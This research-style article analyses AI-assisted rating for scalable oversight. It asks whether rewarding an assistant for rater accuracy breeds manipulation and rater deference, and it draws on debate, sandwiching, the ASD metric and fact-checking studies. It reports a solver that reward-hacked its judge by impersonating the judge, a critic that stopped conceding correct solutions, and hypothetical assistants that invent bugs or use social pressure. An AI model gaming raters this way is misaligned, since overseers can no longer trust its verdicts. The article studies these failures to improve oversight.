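# Does rewarding AI assistance for rater accuracy also reward manipulating raters toward true conclusions?

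## AI-assisted rating and the reward for a correct verdict

In AI-assisted rating, people who judge an AI system's output get help from a second AI system. Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, use these judgements to measure and train their models. A rater might decide whether a summary is faithful, whether a program does what the customer asked, or whether a sentence in a chatbot's answer is true. The second system might search the web for evidence, summarise a long document, or point out mistakes. Researchers treat this as part of "scalable" or "amplified" oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors.

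The assistant is also a trained model, and its developers have to choose what to reward it for. One natural choice, on tasks where the right answer is already known, is to reward the assistant whenever the rater it helped reaches that answer. This might produce assistants that help people check things, but it might also produce assistants that are good at getting people to agree with true statements, which is a different skill.

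### From a rating to a training signal

Developers usually train models on raters' judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. According to Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers do this instead of just collecting good answers written by people because rating is faster and cheaper than writing, and because a comparison carries information that a single good example lacks. The rater can also be another language model, in which case the method is called RLAIF, with "AI" in place of "human". *Rater* covers both humans and models, and papers also use *judge*, *evaluator* or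 *verifier*.

All this rests on an assumption that Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, state openly: for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, while checking a proposed trip is quick. They also say where the assumption fails. A yes-or-no answer is no easier to judge than to produce, unless an explanation comes with it. (A rater's verdict, "correct" or "flawed", is a yes-or-no answer, so the exception will matter.)

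The assumption also weakens as outputs get longer and more technical. Leike and colleagues give as examples machine code, corporate networks, folded proteins, and a new gene in an ecosystem, whose effects show up late. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that drafts contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would take so long to check whether one contract does what the client wanted that even a single rating would be prohibitively expensive. But if a second system points out a flaw in a few lines, a person can read those lines and decide quickly.

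Raters already miss errors in ordinary work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to criticise code, and those models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people hired online to fact-check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Working alone with web access, these raters matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker with a search tool matched it 87.7% of the time. The reference labels came from more careful human raters, so people can do the task, but it was too hard for the raters one can hire in quantity, who had no particular training in fact-checking.

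A rater's mistakes do more damage in training than in a survey, because training rewards the model for whatever the rater wrongly likes, and the model then produces more of it. Rater assistance is meant to reduce these mistakes. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes it as developing an assistant model that helps people spot flaws in AI output.

### Training the helper

The 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues contains an early plan for building such helpers, called *recursive reward modelling*. Developers first train an agent on tasks that people can judge unaided. That agent helps people judge the work of a second agent, the second helps them judge a third, and so on. Their example is a system that writes fantasy novels. A user who had to read every draft would give very few ratings, so an assistant summarises the plot, checks the grammar and follows the development of the characters,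 and the user rates the novel using those notes. Each of these jobs is narrower than writing a novel, which is why the chain can start. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes in one helper would cause larger ones in the next agent.

In this plan, the assistant learns from the user's ratings of its work, as the novelist does. A plot summary therefore earns reward when the user thinks it is a good summary, whether or not it led the user to the right opinion of the novel.

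In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on experiments from his time at OpenAI, Leike (2024) asked whether training a critic to be helpful makes the judge more accurate. People inserted bugs into model-written code and recorded what they were, and developers used this material to train a critic with RLHF. People who compared the critic with ChatGPT found it more helpful, and it missed fewer of the inserted bugs. In a harder test, people had to tell working programs from broken ones without running the code or writing tests for it. They did somewhat better on average with the critic, but the difference could have been noise, and Leike called the result a "maybe". One small and noisy experiment doesn't show that helpful critics fail to make judges more accurate, but the result makes it tempting to reward the critic directly for the judge's accuracy instead of for helpfulness.

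### Tasks with the answer on record

Rewarding AI assistance for a correct verdict requires someone to know the right verdict, which nobody can easily tell on the tasks where raters need help. *Sandwiching* is a research method that avoids this problem by using tasks where some people can tell. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adopted the method from an untested proposal made the year before. The model's ability falls between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who rank below the model, understand the task but lack some skill or knowledge needed to do it reliably. Experts, who rank above it, have everything needed to judge the work.

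The non-experts try to get the model to perform reliably without any help from the experts, including written materials. Once they are satisfied, the experts score the result. Researchers then revise the technique and repeat the process. The aim is a technique that works on the first attempt without an expert check, because no expert will be available to check sufficiently capable systems. Bowman and colleagues also allow a cheaper version in which a test set with recorded answers replaces the experts, and they used it for a first trial in which people answered hard questions with a chatbot's help. The fact-checking work that Bridgers described has the same layers, with ordinary raters at the bottom, the AI fact-checker above them, and expert fact-checkers at the top.

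Sandwiching uses the experts' answers to *evaluate* a way of supervising models. Using them to train the assistant breaks the rule that keeps expert knowledge out of the process until the end. A developer who does this needs new tasks to test how good the assistant is.

Developers can also get such known-answer tasks without experts or test sets. They can run a program to see whether it works. They can also deliberately damage an answer of unknown quality, which gives a pair in which one version is very probably worse. Leike recommends this tampering but cautions that it is hard to make the inserted flaws natural.

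One objection to training an assistant to lead a rater to the right answer is that, if the answer is on record, one could train on it directly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and for that reason kept the labels out of the training in their main experiments. The reply has to be that the assistant learns on tasks with recorded answers so that it can be used on tasks without them, such as those involving contracts and research papers. The approach therefore depends on the right habits carrying over, so it matters a great deal which habits the assistant picked up while the answers were available.

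### Three rewards

Let *y* be the recorded answer for an item and *v* the verdict that the rater gives after reading what the assistant wrote. The **rater-accuracy reward** is

*R* = 1 if *v* = *y*, and *R* = 0 otherwise.

This reward has two natural alternatives. **Approval** is the rater's own rating of what the model supplied, and it doesn't use a recorded answer. Ordinary RLHF rewards approval, and so does recursive reward modelling when it trains a helper. The **persuasion reward** is 1 if *v* = *s*, where *s* is the side the assistant argues for, and 0 otherwise, regardless of *y*.

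Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a version of each, with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. In the approval version, they rewarded a solver model based on the share of eight judge votes that accepted its solution. The reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less and less, and eventually the share of correct answers fell. The solver had learned to insert commentary impersonating the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

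The persuasion setup rewarded a critic for every vote against the solution, whether or not the solution was right. This arrangement comes from debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

A side experiment tested the rater-accuracy reward by rewarding a critic when the judge reached the true verdict, which meant defending good solutions and refuting bad ones. Progress was slow. In a companion run, the critic learned to classify the solutions accurately itself, so it could tell good solutions from bad ones but had trouble conveying this to the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or the feedback was noisy.

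A small example from code review shows exactly how persuasion differs from accuracy. A programmer has written a function that sorts a list of numbers and returns the second-to-last element, but the specification asks for the second-largest *distinct* value. The function returns the wrong value when the largest number occurs twice, so the recorded answer is "flawed".

| The assistant argues for | The rater's verdict | Persuasion reward | Rater-accuracy reward |
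|---|---|---|---|
| "flawed" (true) | "flawed" | 1 | 1 |
| "flawed" (true) | "correct" | 0 | 0 |
| "correct" (false) | "correct" | 1 | 0 |
| "correct" (false) | "flawed" | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the function looks tidy, so the rater accepts "correct" 80% of the time when the assistant argues for it, but accepts "flawed" only 60% of the time when the assistant argues for that. If the assistant can choose its side and is rewarded for persuasion, it should argue that the function is correct, for an expected reward of 0.8 rather than 0.6. If it is rewarded for rater accuracy, that false argument has an expected reward of only 0.2, because it earns something only when the rater rejects it, while the true argument has an expected reward of 0.6. Rewarding accuracy is an improvement because the assistant earns nothing by leading the rater to a falsehood, however gullible the rater is.

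The upper half of the table is less comforting, because the two rewards are equal whenever the assistant argues for the true verdict. Once an assistant knows the answer and has learned to argue for it, further training teaches it to be more persuasive.

### Four ways to "flawed"

Four assistants might review this function and all give the right answer. The first writes only "it is flawed". The second writes that every experienced reviewer sees the flaw. The third claims that the flaw is in how the function handles negative numbers. The fourth writes "try [5, 5, 3]: it returns 5 and should return 3". In each case the rater enters "flawed", which matches the record, so the assistant earns a reward of 1.

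The rater can check the test case in a few seconds. Sorted, the list is 3, 5, 5, so the second-to-last element is 5, while the second-largest distinct value is 3. If the function had removed duplicates before sorting, it would have returned 3, and the rater would have caught the assistant's error. *Verification* means reaching a verdict through a check that, like this one, could have come out the other way. The assumption that judging is easier than producing holds again here, because the list [5, 5, 3] takes some thought to find and almost none to check.

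"It is flawed" is a *bare assertion* that gives the rater nothing to check. A rater who accepts it does so because the assistant said it, which is *deference*. The remark about experienced reviewers adds social pressure but no information about the code.

The complaint about negative numbers is false, though it looks more like help because it names a cause. Given [−1, −4, −2], the function sorts the list to [−4, −2, −1] and correctly returns −2. McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs like this could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Here the function also has a real bug, so a rater who accepts the complaint without checking it reaches the right verdict, and the message earns its point. A rater who tried some negative numbers would find nothing wrong and might well enter "correct", which would reduce the reward to 0.

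An assistant could also send the assertion, the appeal to reviewers and the negative-numbers story, word for word, about a function that works perfectly. If it invented a failing test case for that function, the rater could work through the case and see that it was false. Shah and colleagues worry that a rater who is "spoon-fed" the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would leave little point in having the rater. In the training data, all four messages receive the same reward. If the assistant learns only from that reward, it is unclear what would lead it to look for the test case [5, 5, 3].

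## When the reward favours deference over checking

Under the rater-accuracy reward, the assistant gains when the rater's verdict is right, which is also what a conscientious rater wants. Game theorists call this a common-interest signalling game. A sender sees the true state of the world and chooses a message, and a receiver who sees only the message chooses an action. Both do well exactly when the action suits the state. In the code-review example, the assistant is the sender, the rater is the receiver, and the states are "flawed" and "correct".

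Suppose for now that the assistant always knows the state. Its best message on each item is the *m* that maximises

P(*v* = *y* | *m*),

the probability that the rater enters the recorded answer after reading *m*. The content of *m* matters only through its effect on the verdict. Imagine an assistant that opens its reviews with "This function" when the code is flawed and "The function" when it works, and a rater who has noticed the habit. The rater is right every time without looking at the code. If both players swapped the two openings, they would do just as well. As *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (2012) points out, the mapping from states to signals in such games is often arbitrary. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the message has nothing to do with the state and the receiver ignores it, so a shared goal doesn't guarantee that anything gets across at all.

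Codes like this are a known problem when two networks are trained together for accuracy. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives an example in which a full stop signals a positive review and a comma a negative one. An assistant working with a human rater doesn't need a special code, because every English speaker already understands "It is flawed." If the rater reliably accepts that verdict, the assistant can't earn a higher reward by giving a test case.

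*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an assistant with exactly the person's goals must sometimes hide information. In one of its examples, a user wants to install one of ten versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions will work with the user's other software, but it can only remove entries from the list that the user sees. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that the user picks one that works.

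Another example from Emmons and colleagues involves a person who makes mistakes, more often when the options are close in value. A command has two settings, one better than the other by either 1 point or 7. The full manual gives the better setting and the size of the difference. A short summary gives only the better setting, so the person treats the difference as 4, the average. Under the paper's error model, the person picks the worse setting about 13% of the time after reading the manual and about 2% of the time after reading the summary. An assistant whose only objective is the person's success should therefore withhold the manual.

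Emmons and colleagues also proved that an assistant with private knowledge no longer needs to hide things once it can send the person messages freely, because it can tell the person what to do. They add that messages take time and that people misunderstand them. This result offers little reassurance about AI-assisted rating, because telling the rater what to enter is a bare assertion.

### The arithmetic of assisted accuracy

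So far the assistant has always been right. Let *a* be the fraction of items on which it is right, and split the rater's results accordingly. The agreement rate *q*₁ is how often the rater is right on items where the assistant is right, and the correction rate *q*₀ is how often the rater is right on items where the assistant is wrong. The rater's overall accuracy, which is also the assistant's expected reward, is

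accuracy = *a*·*q*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*q*₀.

A rater who always defers has *q*₁ = 1 and *q*₀ = 0, so their accuracy is *a*. A rater who checks will catch some of the assistant's errors but also reject some correct answers. As an invented example, such a rater might have *q*₁ = 0.92 and *q*₀ = 0.60.

| Assistant's accuracy *a* | Accuracy of deferring rater | Accuracy of checking rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.920 |
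| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.904 |
| 0.88 | 0.880 | 0.882 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.824 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.760 |

If an assistant is right on 950 of 1,000 items, the checking rater corrects 30 of the 50 wrong answers but makes 76 of the 950 right ones wrong, for a net loss of 46 correct answers. If the assistant is right on only 700, the same rater corrects 180 answers and makes 56 wrong, for a net gain of 124.

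Deference gives the higher score when

*a* > *a*·*q*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*q*₀,

which rearranges to

*a* > *q*₀ / (*q*₀ + 1 − *q*₁).

With these figures the break-even point is 0.60/0.68, or about 0.88. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested was right 87.7% of the time, so a rater with these rates would be almost equally accurate checking it (0.881) or copying it (0.877). If the fact-checker were slightly better, copying would be more accurate than checking.

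The break-even point depends heavily on how easy the check is. If the assistant supplies evidence like the list [5, 5, 3], *q*₁ might be 0.99, and deference would score higher only when *a* exceeded 0.98. If the evidence never leads a rater to reject a right answer, checking always scores at least as well as deference, and the two tie when *a* = 1.

People are sometimes less accurate when they use their own judgement than if they had deferred to the AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so they would have scored 11 percentage points higher by always following the advice.

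Therefore, neither the rater's accuracy nor the share of recommendations the rater follows shows whether the rater can tell good advice from bad. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI system that is right two-thirds of the time. People who follow it two-thirds of the time are right on every item if they override only its mistakes, but on only one item in three if they override only its correct answers. The range of possible accuracy narrows as they follow the system more often, and people who always follow it are as accurate as the system.

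*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires a person to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the distinction. The natural measure of this ability is how much more often the rater accepts the assistant's answer when it is right than when it is wrong, or *q*₁ − (1 − *q*₀). The checking rater accepts 92% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.52. The deferring rater's difference is 0, but at *a* = 0.95 the assistant earns more reward with the deferring rater.

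Deference can still be rational. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes a rational person as estimating how likely the recommendation is to be right and then deciding whether to follow it. A rater who knows that the assistant is right 95% of the time, and that their own checks are wrong more than 5% of the time, should stop checking. Both players may therefore drift towards deference during training, since the assistant does well by making assertions and the rater does well by accepting them. This would be fine if the only aim were to get accurate verdicts on the training tasks.

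### When the assistant knows every training answer

Known-answer tasks are likely to have the highest *a*. The assistant may have mastered them, or its developers may have given it the recorded answers so that it can practise explaining. In either case, *a* approaches 1 and the reward approaches *q*₁.

The more accurate the assistant is, the less the correction rate affects the reward. Raising *q*₁ by one percentage point adds *a* points to the reward, while raising *q*₀ by one point adds 1 − *a*. A one-point rise in *q*₁ therefore adds 19 times as much as the same rise in *q*₀ at *a* = 0.95, and 99 times as much at *a* = 0.99. An assistant at *a* = 0.99 that could turn the checking rater into a deferring one would gain 7.9 points from the higher *q*₁ and lose 0.6 from *q*₀ falling to zero. Training therefore pushes the assistant toward making raters defer, unless the developer reweights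 the reward to give more weight to cases where the assistant is wrong.

When *a* = 1, the correction rate drops out. It also cannot be measured, because the assistant makes no errors for raters to correct. A developer who saw assisted raters score 100% could not tell from the training data whether those raters would catch nine errors in ten or none.

The developer would then give the assistant to raters on tasks without recorded answers, such as the thousand-page contracts. Suppose the assistant is right on 70% of these. Raters who had got used to agreeing with it would be right 70% of the time instead of 82.4%, and the developer would have no recorded answers to measure the loss against. The training would have rewarded habits that help raters only when the assistant is nearly always right.

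### When evidence earns more

By the same arithmetic, an assistant below the break-even point does better by giving the rater something to check. The assistant doesn't know which of its answers are wrong, or it would change them. But if it attaches a test case to each verdict, some of the test cases will fail when the rater tries them. The rater will then enter the opposite verdict, and the assistant will earn a point it would have lost with a bare assertion.

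Emmons and colleagues also give an example of this, in which an assistant tries to install software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. With error logging off, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the user should give up and get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the user can run the experiment only when the installation has worked, for an expected value of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which exposes its own failures. More generally, Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant that knows nothing the person doesn't never needs to hide information to do as well as possible. Training is roughly the opposite case, because the assistant has the answer and the rater doesn't.

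A rater's uncertainty about the assistant can have a similar effect. Suppose that half of a rater's items come with an assistant that is right 95% of the time and half with one that is right 60% of the time. A rater who can tell them apart should defer to the first and check the second. If the rater can't, the assistance is right 77.5% of the time on average, which is below the break-even point, so the rater should check everything (for an accuracy of 0.848 instead of 0.775). The better assistant then has to supply evidence that survives a check, even though its word alone would have been good enough. Once raters can recognise the better assistant, whether from its style or from seeing their own scores, it can go back to making assertions without evidence.

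Economists have studied how trust removes the need to explain. Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, modelled an adviser who recommends an action and a decision-maker who can take the action or leave things as they are. Explaining takes effort from the adviser and understanding takes effort from the decision-maker, and the explanation gets through with a probability equal to the product of the two efforts. If the action is good the decision-maker gains *r*ᴴ, and if it is bad they receive *r*ᴸ, which is negative. A decision-maker who believes that the action is good with probability α will take it without understanding why if

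α > −*r*ᴸ / (*r*ᴴ − *r*ᴸ).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the threshold is 0.8. Below it, the decision-maker acts only if the adviser substantiates the recommendation. Above it, the decision-maker accepts the recommendation without checking, so an adviser who doesn't know whether the action is good stops explaining. Crossing the threshold makes the decision-maker worse off, because they go from acting only on recommendations they understand to be good to accepting every recommendation, which just above the threshold has an expected gain of almost zero.

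Dewatripont and Tirole's model differs importantly from the rater-accuracy reward, because its adviser always wants the action approved, as under a persuasion reward. Effort also reduces the adviser's payoff in the model, whereas it doesn't reduce an assistant's reward in training unless developers penalise long messages. Even so, training may well produce the bare assertion "flawed" before it produces a failing test case, which is harder to find. I would therefore not rely on the model's exact threshold, but an assistant likewise has no reason to substantiate a verdict that the rater would accept anyway.

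A decision-maker's distrust can give the adviser a reason to explain again. When the adviser knows whether the action is good, Dewatripont and Tirole find two possible outcomes in a range above the threshold. In one, the decision-maker rubber-stamps the recommendation. In the other, the decision-maker expects an explanation and treats its absence as a bad sign, so an adviser with a good case has to provide one. A rater who refuses to enter "flawed" without a failing test case would put an assistant in the same position.

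The rater also needs the time and skill to use the assistance. Dewatripont and Tirole give the example of a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A reader with one minute to look at it can only ask whether the author is competent and honest, so for that reader the proof is no better than an assertion.

A rater who refuses bare assertions may still accept bad arguments. Suppose a rater accepts "it is flawed" 60% of the time and a working test case 95% of the time, but accepts the false story about negative numbers 97% of the time because it sounds expert and they never test it. The false story then earns the most reward on functions that really are flawed. Evidence earns more than bad arguments only if the rater checks well enough to reject them.

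### OpenTrust and the agent score difference

If accuracy can't distinguish a rater who checks from one who defers, researchers need another way to compare oversight methods. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) make this argument in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* with an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which the AI system can choose any answer and the judge believes it with probability 1. In their test on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, and 100% of the time when they told it the answer. OpenTrust would therefore beat any method that pairs a strong model with a weak judge on judge accuracy, even though it involves no oversight.

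Their alternative is the **agent score difference** (ASD). Researchers run the method twice on each question, once with the AI system arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let *p*⊤ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and *p*⊥ the probability that the judge gives the false answer in the second. Then

ASD = log *p*⊤ − log *p*⊥.

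If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is 0.

The ASD differs from the rater-accuracy reward in where the incentive comes from. With the answers on record, an assistant under OpenTrust earns 1 for the truth and 0 for a falsehood, but this very strong incentive comes entirely from the record. The ASD measures how much more the truth would earn than a falsehood if the assistant were scored only on winning the judge's agreement. A judge who believes everything would agree with either, so the ASD is zero.

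Sudhir and colleagues calculated the ASD with a squared-error score to avoid infinite values. The formula they give simplifies to 2(*p*⊤ − *p*⊥), twice the difference between the judge's acceptance of true and false claims, with a maximum of 2. They used 100 of the mathematics problems, with plausible wrong answers written by a model. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. The agents were three stronger models, two of which were tested both with and without a calculator.

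| Method | What the judge sees | Average ASD |
|---|---|---|
| NaiveJudge | The question alone | 1.235 |
| Propaganda | One argument for one side | 1.229 |
| Consultancy | One side, with the judge asking questions | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Debate | Arguments for both sides | 1.366 to 1.423 |

A judge who read one argument gave the truth no greater advantage than a judge who read nothing. A judge who could question the system did far worse, and Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. Debate did best, but only modestly better than the judge working alone. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, could evidently solve many of these problems unaided, so the experiment doesn't resemble the cases in which a rater needs help.

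Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment small and demonstrative, and want more questions and judges. They note that the method depends on how well a model told to argue for a falsehood imitates a dishonest one. A real mistake might look different, since an assistant that believes its wrong answer may give fewer signs of trouble than one told to lie. They also suggest looking at the worst scores, because an average can hide rare disasters, such as a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses.

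### Truth from falsehood, or checking from persuasion?

The ASD does detect pure deference. If we treat the acceptance rates from the earlier example as probabilities, the checking rater has *p*⊤ = 0.92 and *p*⊥ = 0.40, for an ASD of about 0.83, and the deferring rater has an ASD of 0. This improves on accuracy, which ranked the deferring rater higher at *a* = 0.95.

But a rater can get the same 0.83 by responding only to tone, without checking anything. This happens if a model sounds confident when it argues for the truth and hesitant when it argues for a falsehood, and the rater accepts 92% of confident messages and 40% of hesitant ones.

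Manipulation can even raise the score. Suppose an unassisted rater gives the true answer a probability (*p*⊤) of 0.6 and the false one (*p*⊥) 0.4, for an ASD of 0.41. An assistant then adds an appeal to what experienced reviewers think. The appeal is more persuasive when it supports the answer the rater already leaned towards, so *p*⊤ rises to 0.9 and *p*⊥ only to 0.5. The ASD rises to 0.59, although the rater has no new evidence about the code. The metric therefore measures how well a given judge tells truth from falsehood with a given set of arguments, whatever method the judge uses.

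A stricter standard comes from research on prover–verifier games, in which one model tries to convince another that its answer is right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines a prover as "checkable" if there is a verifier that the prover can always convince when its answer is correct, and that no adversarial proof can trick into accepting an incorrect one. A rater who listens for confidence fails this test as soon as a lying assistant learns to sound confident. A rater who relies on "This function" and "The function" also fails, because a lying assistant can use either phrase. A rater who works through [5, 5, 3] correctly passes on that item, since no wording changes what the function returns. This standard is hard to test because it covers every possible adversarial proof, and an experiment can try only some of them.

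## How raters use the assistance they are given

Several experiments have measured how accurate raters are when their AI assistant is right and when it is wrong. None of the assistants was trained on the rater-accuracy reward. Jain and colleagues trained their fact-checker to imitate fact-checks written by people, then used a model of those people's preferences to choose which of its outputs to display. The other assistants were general-purpose models following a prompt. The results therefore show which kinds of help would earn the reward from real raters, but not what an assistant would learn to do if developers trained it on that reward.

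### Evidence with and without a verdict

The fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains whether each claim holds, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. Each step produces its own part of the output, so Jain and colleagues could show raters some parts and hide others. Each rater was in one of ten groups of about 72 people. One group rated sentences without assistance. Eight groups saw different selections from the output, ranging from the search results alone to everything, including a confidence score. The last group saw two full outputs, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and the other with the case that it was inaccurate.

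The main comparison covers the 280 of the 1,918 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. The researchers measured confidence by running the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and calculating the share of usable runs that agreed on the most common verdict. That share was at most 62% for these 280 sentences. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of them and people working alone were right on 67.3%, so human raters still had something to add here.

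| What the rater saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the fact-checker | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the fact-checker's accuracy.)

Quotations raised accuracy by 8 percentage points where the fact-checker was right and did no harm where it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by almost 7 more points where the fact-checker was right, but lowered it by about 19 where the fact-checker was wrong. Raters who saw everything therefore over-relied on the fact-checker, meaning that they did much worse on its mistakes than people who had no help. Only search results with quotations gave significantly higher overall accuracy than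 working alone.

When the fact-checker was wrong, its verdict did less damage alone than with supporting information. Raters who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse than unassisted raters, but the difference could have been chance. For raters who also saw a confidence score or an explanation, the loss was statistically significant. The explanations evidently made both right and wrong verdicts more convincing. Search results alone, and the pair of opposing outputs, neither helped nor hurt. Raters may have ignored them, especially the opposing outputs, which contained twice as much text as any other version.

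Neither warnings nor bonuses prevented over-reliance. The tutorial told assisted raters that the fact-checker was still learning and could make mistakes, and every display carried a caution. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Among unassisted raters, those offered the bonus did better than those who weren't on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong (67.1% versus 61.4%), so they seem to have tried harder. But raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them with or without the bonus.

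Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the fact-checker's *final verdict* was right, but a wrong verdict can follow from good evidence. Raters given quotations scored 64.0% on the sentences with wrong verdicts, and some of them may have read a sound quotation and drawn the conclusion that the fact-checker had missed. A program also made sure that every quotation came word for word from a web page. So the experiment shows that genuine quotations are fairly safe to give to raters, but it doesn't show how raters would cope with an assistant that had learned to choose quotations to sway them.

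### Which form of help would earn more

On all 280 sentences, quotations alone beat the fuller output by 3.5 points. But if a developer computed the reward only on sentences that the fact-checker gets right, as happens when the assistant gets every training answer right, the average reward would be 0.793 for quotations and 0.86 for the fuller output. An assistant that could choose what to display would then get more reward by adding its verdict and reasoning, and its reward would never reflect the 19-point loss.

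The assistant doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen. With the rates in the table, the fuller output gets more reward whenever the fact-checker is right on more than about 74% of items, well below its 87.7% accuracy on the whole set. The 74% is only a rough guide, because the rates come from the hardest sentences and may well differ on easier ones. Still, Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help did better than quotations on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident.

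Raters were most useful in this study when the fact-checker was not confident. Jain and colleagues accepted its confident verdicts and sent the other 280 sentences to raters who saw its quotations, then took the raters' majority vote. The combined system was right 91.3% of the time, 3.6 percentage points better than the fact-checker alone. The raters improved the result because they judged only the sentences on which the fact-checker was often wrong.

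The effect of assistance also depends on how practised the raters are. In a later wave of experiments, the same pool of people had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 difficult sentences. On those difficult sentences, quotations now made no measurable difference, and the full output with its confidence score reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. People could take part in several versions during this wave, so the comparison is less clean than the earlier one. But it suggests that a developer can't rely on a single measurement of which help works best, because help that suits beginners can make them less accurate as they improve.

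### Fewer corrections across eight sets of tasks

Fact-checking could be unusual because much of it is looking things up. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of judgements. They collected 35,613 ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The judgements included whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each item in each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

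They tried two kinds of help. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence in each, to discourage raters from just picking its top answer. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The rater could change any of the answers and then reviewed a final response.

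| Form of help | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | rose by 7.3 points | fell from 62.5% to 61.7% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | fell from 36.2% to 21.8% | rose by 11.5 points | rose from 62.5% to 64.5% |

The correction rate, shown in the first column of figures, fell by about two-fifths in both cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because each model was wrong on more than a third of the items and the losses on those items roughly cancelled the gains on the rest. Models would probably be wrong much less often on training tasks. If the same changes held on a set where the model was right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would rise by about 6 points with the three answers and about 10 with the smaller questions. The reward would then clearly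 improve, even though the help had made raters much worse at catching mistakes.

Some of those mistakes would be serious. On one set of detailed household plans, raters identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans without assistance, 81.2% with the three answers, and 84.9% with the smaller questions. They were better at approving safe plans with either kind of assistance.

Offering alternatives did little to help raters notice when Sonnet's top choice was wrong. In those cases, when the list also included the right answer, raters who chose from the list picked it only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the reply preferences. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top choice, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Either the reasons given for the wrong answers were more convincing, or people and the model tend to favour the same wrong answers.

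One of the deception items shows how this can happen. A user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched the user's demographic group. The chatbot chose "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive, which is the recorded answer. One reason Sonnet gave for "not deceptive" was that the chatbot had truthfully said it lacked the information. Sonnet also correctly pointed out, as a reason for "deceptive", that the earlier reply implied a male user. Two of the three assisted raters still chose "not deceptive".

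Raters can also defer without being convinced. In another deception item, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and told its manager about the tips. The recorded answer was "not deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed. All three raters who had help from Sonnet, which classified the message to the manager as deceptive, also answered "deceptive", but their average confidence was lower than that of the unassisted raters.

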